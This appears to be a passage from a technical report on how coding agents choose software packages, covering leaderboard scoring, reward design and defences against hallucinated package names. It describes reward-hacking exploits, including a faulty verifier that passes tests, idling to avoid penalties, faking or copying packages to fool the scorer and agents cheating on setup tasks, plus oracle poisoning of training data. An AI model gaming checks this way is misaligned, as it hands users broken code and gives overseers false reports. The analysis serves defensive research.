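Agent A would rank first on a leaderboard based on tests, but it adds a package in most situations, which helps only when the task needs one.

To combine the results, let T be the share of tests passed, C the share of good choices, and w the weight given to tests:

S = wT + (1 − w)C

With equal weights, A scores 76.5% and B 85.5%. With 90% of the weight on tests, A scores 88.9% and B 85.1%. The two agents tie when w, the weight on tests, is about 78%. At that weight, a failed test counts about 3.6 times as much as a poor choice. That ratio could be reasonable for a throwaway script, but it is probably too high for software that a team will maintain for years, because developers usually notice a failed test at once and may never notice an unneeded package.

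The comparison also depends on the weights within C. A company that mostly starts new projects may care most about whether the agent adds the right packages. If the family that measures this counted for more than two-thirds of C, A would also have the better score for choices.

With 100 tasks each, A's seven-point lead in tests has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, treating the two sets of results as independent, so it may be luck. B's 25-point lead in choices has a margin of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't support naming a winner, and that the rule for combining results can change which system comes out ahead.

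Some failures are too serious to average with the rest. Suppose one of B's 14 bad choices was to install a release with reported malware. The formula gives this the same weight as adding an extra date library. The fixed rules in the draft standard should therefore be pass-or-fail conditions, reported separately. B would fail the rule against installing such releases, and its developers would have to fix the problem before anyone used it, however good its average.

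### A reward for choosing well

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks, then makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward for code on running the program whenever tests or a compiler are available. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns that none of the rewards it examined guarantees that code is correct beyond the tests used.

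A model rewarded for passing tests may not learn to choose dependencies well. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt is scored by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose one attempt uses the standard library, another uses a package the project already has, and two install new packages. If all four pass, each gets a reward of 1, the average is 1, and every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing about which choice was better.

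The reward can also encourage poor choices. If attempts that add a package pass 95% of the time and those that reuse existing code pass 90%, training will gradually favour adding packages, including in projects that don't need them.

A better reward subtracts something for bad choices:

R = T − 0.2U − 0.5V − P

T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. U is the number of unneeded packages the agent added. V is the number of versions it chose that had a known flaw when a compatible fixed version was available. P is the number of policy violations, such as using an unapproved registry or a banned licence. The weights are illustrative.

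| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes with an existing package | 1.0 |
| Passes but adds one unneeded package | 0.8 |
| Passes with a needed package in a vulnerable version | 0.5 |
| Passes with a needed package from an unapproved registry | 0 |
| Fails and adds nothing | 0 |

The weights determine the trade-offs. For example, a penalty of 0.2 means that an unneeded package is worth adding if it raises the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. Anyone who finds that threshold too low can increase the penalty.

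An agent could exploit this reward by never adding a dependency. If a task requires checking signed messages and the project has no cryptography library, the agent could write a faulty verifier that still passes the tests and receive the full reward of 1.0. On a harder task, an honest attempt might have a 40% chance of passing and a 50% chance of breaking a policy rule. Its expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent would score higher by doing nothing.

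Researchers who train models to write secure code have run into the same problem. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that empty code would always be "safe", so its reward also discourages answers much shorter than the model's original answer. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 60% of its reward on tests and 40% on a security scan, so a program that fails every test but triggers no warnings still earns 0.4. In the paper's pilot evaluation, every program passed the scan, so the security part of the reward couldn't distinguish between them.

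*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examined Python libraries that models helped to write without dependencies. Simple modules needed only one or two rounds of work, but larger subsystems needed a developer to guide the design. Training an agent never to add packages would therefore do little harm on small functions, but the agent would struggle with larger subsystems, where outside code helps most.

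One remedy is to subtract another 1 when a task needs an outside package and the agent doesn't use a suitable one. The home-made verifier then earns 0, and doing nothing on the harder task earns −1, which is worse than trying. The training tasks should also come in pairs, so an agent can't do well by always or never adding packages.

When no suitable package is available, the new penalty gives the agent a reason to fake one. Training should therefore include some impossible tasks and reward the agent for stopping and saying what is missing. It should give that reward only when the task is impossible, or the agent will learn to give up on difficult tasks.

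Other exploits depend on how the scorer counts packages. An agent could copy a library's source into the project so that the manifest doesn't change, or import an existing package without using it to earn credit for reuse. The scorer should therefore check all the files the agent leaves behind and which functions the agent's code calls. It can catch fake packages by comparing the installed ones with the registry's copies.

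Counting unneeded packages is harder. Researchers can decide in advance what a project needs when they construct the task, but in real projects somebody has to judge which packages are needed. Penalizing every added package would punish good choices along with bad ones.

### Reducing invented package names

Researchers have made more progress on getting agents to choose packages that exist, which is one narrow part of the decision. A program can check whether a package exists, so this skill is easy to measure and train.

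*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing an install command with a package name that isn't on a list. A model writes text one token (a word fragment) at a time, choosing each from a set of probabilities. When PackMonitor detects that the model is writing a package name in an install command, it sets the probability of a token to zero if adding that token couldn't lead to a name on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. PackMonitor doesn't restrict the rest of the model's text.

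PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so PackMonitor builds a map of allowed continuations from the package list in advance and reuses it. In tests on five models, hallucinated packages fell to zero and each response took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.

The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, because the model can't write an unlisted name in an install command. But the model may still name the wrong package. For example, PackMonitor will let a model install `tabula` to read PDFs, because that name is on PyPI. Blocking an invented name could also push the model towards a similar name that belongs to an unrelated package. PackMonitor acts only on install commands, so an agent could still write an invented name into a manifest. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial models rarely have.

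If an agent's harness already looks up every package name before installation, PackMonitor does little more than reduce failed attempts. It would be more useful if it used a company's list of approved packages instead of the whole registry, because it would then also enforce the company's policy.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, change the model itself with a method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming questions, and a program checks each package name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then treats three kinds of text differently. It makes valid package names more likely and invented names less likely, and it keeps the remaining text close to what the model wrote before. The total loss, which training tries to reduce, is

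L = L_valid + 1.25 L_invented + L_other

For an invented name, the loss is

L_invented = −log σ(−β log(π/π₀))

π is the probability that the model now gives the name, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β sets the strength, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is about 0.69. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. The pressure therefore fades as the name becomes rare, which helps to keep training from damaging the rest of the model.

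When a question stops producing invented names, the model rewrites it in different words and training continues. This lowered the rate of invented names to 3.9% on reworded questions that weren't used in training, compared with 12.7% for training on the original wording alone.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
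| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

These are large reductions, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained on 20 questions, chosen because they produced invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of them. The results therefore show that the method works on reworded questions, but not that it works on new tasks. The larger model also became somewhat worse at coding.

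If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the program finds it on PyPI and marks it as valid, so training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names. The low registration rate that Churilov found suggests that few invented names would be registered by chance, but an attacker could deliberately register the ones that models suggest most.

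Using an older copy of the registry would exclude recent registrations, but it would also make the method suppress legitimate new packages. As a compromise, training could use a probability like the one from Hillah and colleagues to skip doubtful names instead of reinforcing or suppressing them.

Training can reinforce a bad package recommendation even when the lookup is correct. In one of the paper's examples, training raised the probability of `wsgiref`, although programs don't need a package to use this module because it comes with Python. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) uses targeted changes to a model's parameters to pursue the same goal as adaptive unlearning.

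*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven defences that leave the model unchanged. Eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. Retrieval searches the registry and adds likely packages to the prompt. Self-refinement has the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. The other four adjust the choice of tokens using a second model or the model's own inner layers. The table gives the hallucinated share of recommended packages as a simple average over the eight models.

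| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 29.8% |
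| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 27.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Retrieval did best overall but made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused this. According to the paper's abstract, retrieval reduced hallucinations in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show a reduction in 24 and the lowest rate of any method in 19.

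Djire and colleagues also measured whether the recommendations were useful, because a model can avoid hallucinations by recommending nothing. For each task, they listed packages with descriptions similar to the one that inspired the task. A model's score combined the share of its recommendations that were on the list with the share of the list that it recommended, and an empty answer scored zero. Greedy decoding had the best balance of usefulness and accuracy among the methods they scored on both. A similar description only roughly indicates that a package fits the task, but this kind of score would detect an agent that never adds a package.

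When the request itself named a package that didn't exist, Mistral-7B's hallucination rate without a defence rose by an average of 47.8 percentage points. With these requests, retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. The methods that only adjust tokens did much worse, probably because they never check the name against anything outside the model. The models tested were small and had no tools, so these rates don't apply to current coding agents, but those agents probably also need an outside check.

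### Training the whole decision

No published work seems to train an agent on the whole decision, from whether to add a package to which version to install. Vangala and Malik recommend training that rewards working code with no more dependencies than it needs, but they haven't tried it.

Instructions may achieve part of this with less effort. In Matter's experiments, a tool for reporting problems had no effect by itself, and neither model used it in any of its runs. A general policy against cheating didn't help by itself either. The most effective setup combined a direct rule against replacing missing packages with the reporting tool and an automatic end to the run once the agent had used it. With this setup, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs.

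The result depended on the harness. With Qwen3.5-Plus in the SetupX harness, the same measures eliminated cheating only after Matter changed how the model called its tools. In the Repo2Run harness, cheating persisted in 13 of 16 runs after that change. It stopped only when Matter also replaced the harness's prompt, which had stressed passing the tests, and removed the reminder about tests after every step.

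Anyone who trains an agent to choose dependencies should test it in harnesses that weren't part of the training, with unfamiliar packages and policies. They should also compare it with the untrained model given clear instructions and a hook, because training is worthwhile only if the trained agent does better.
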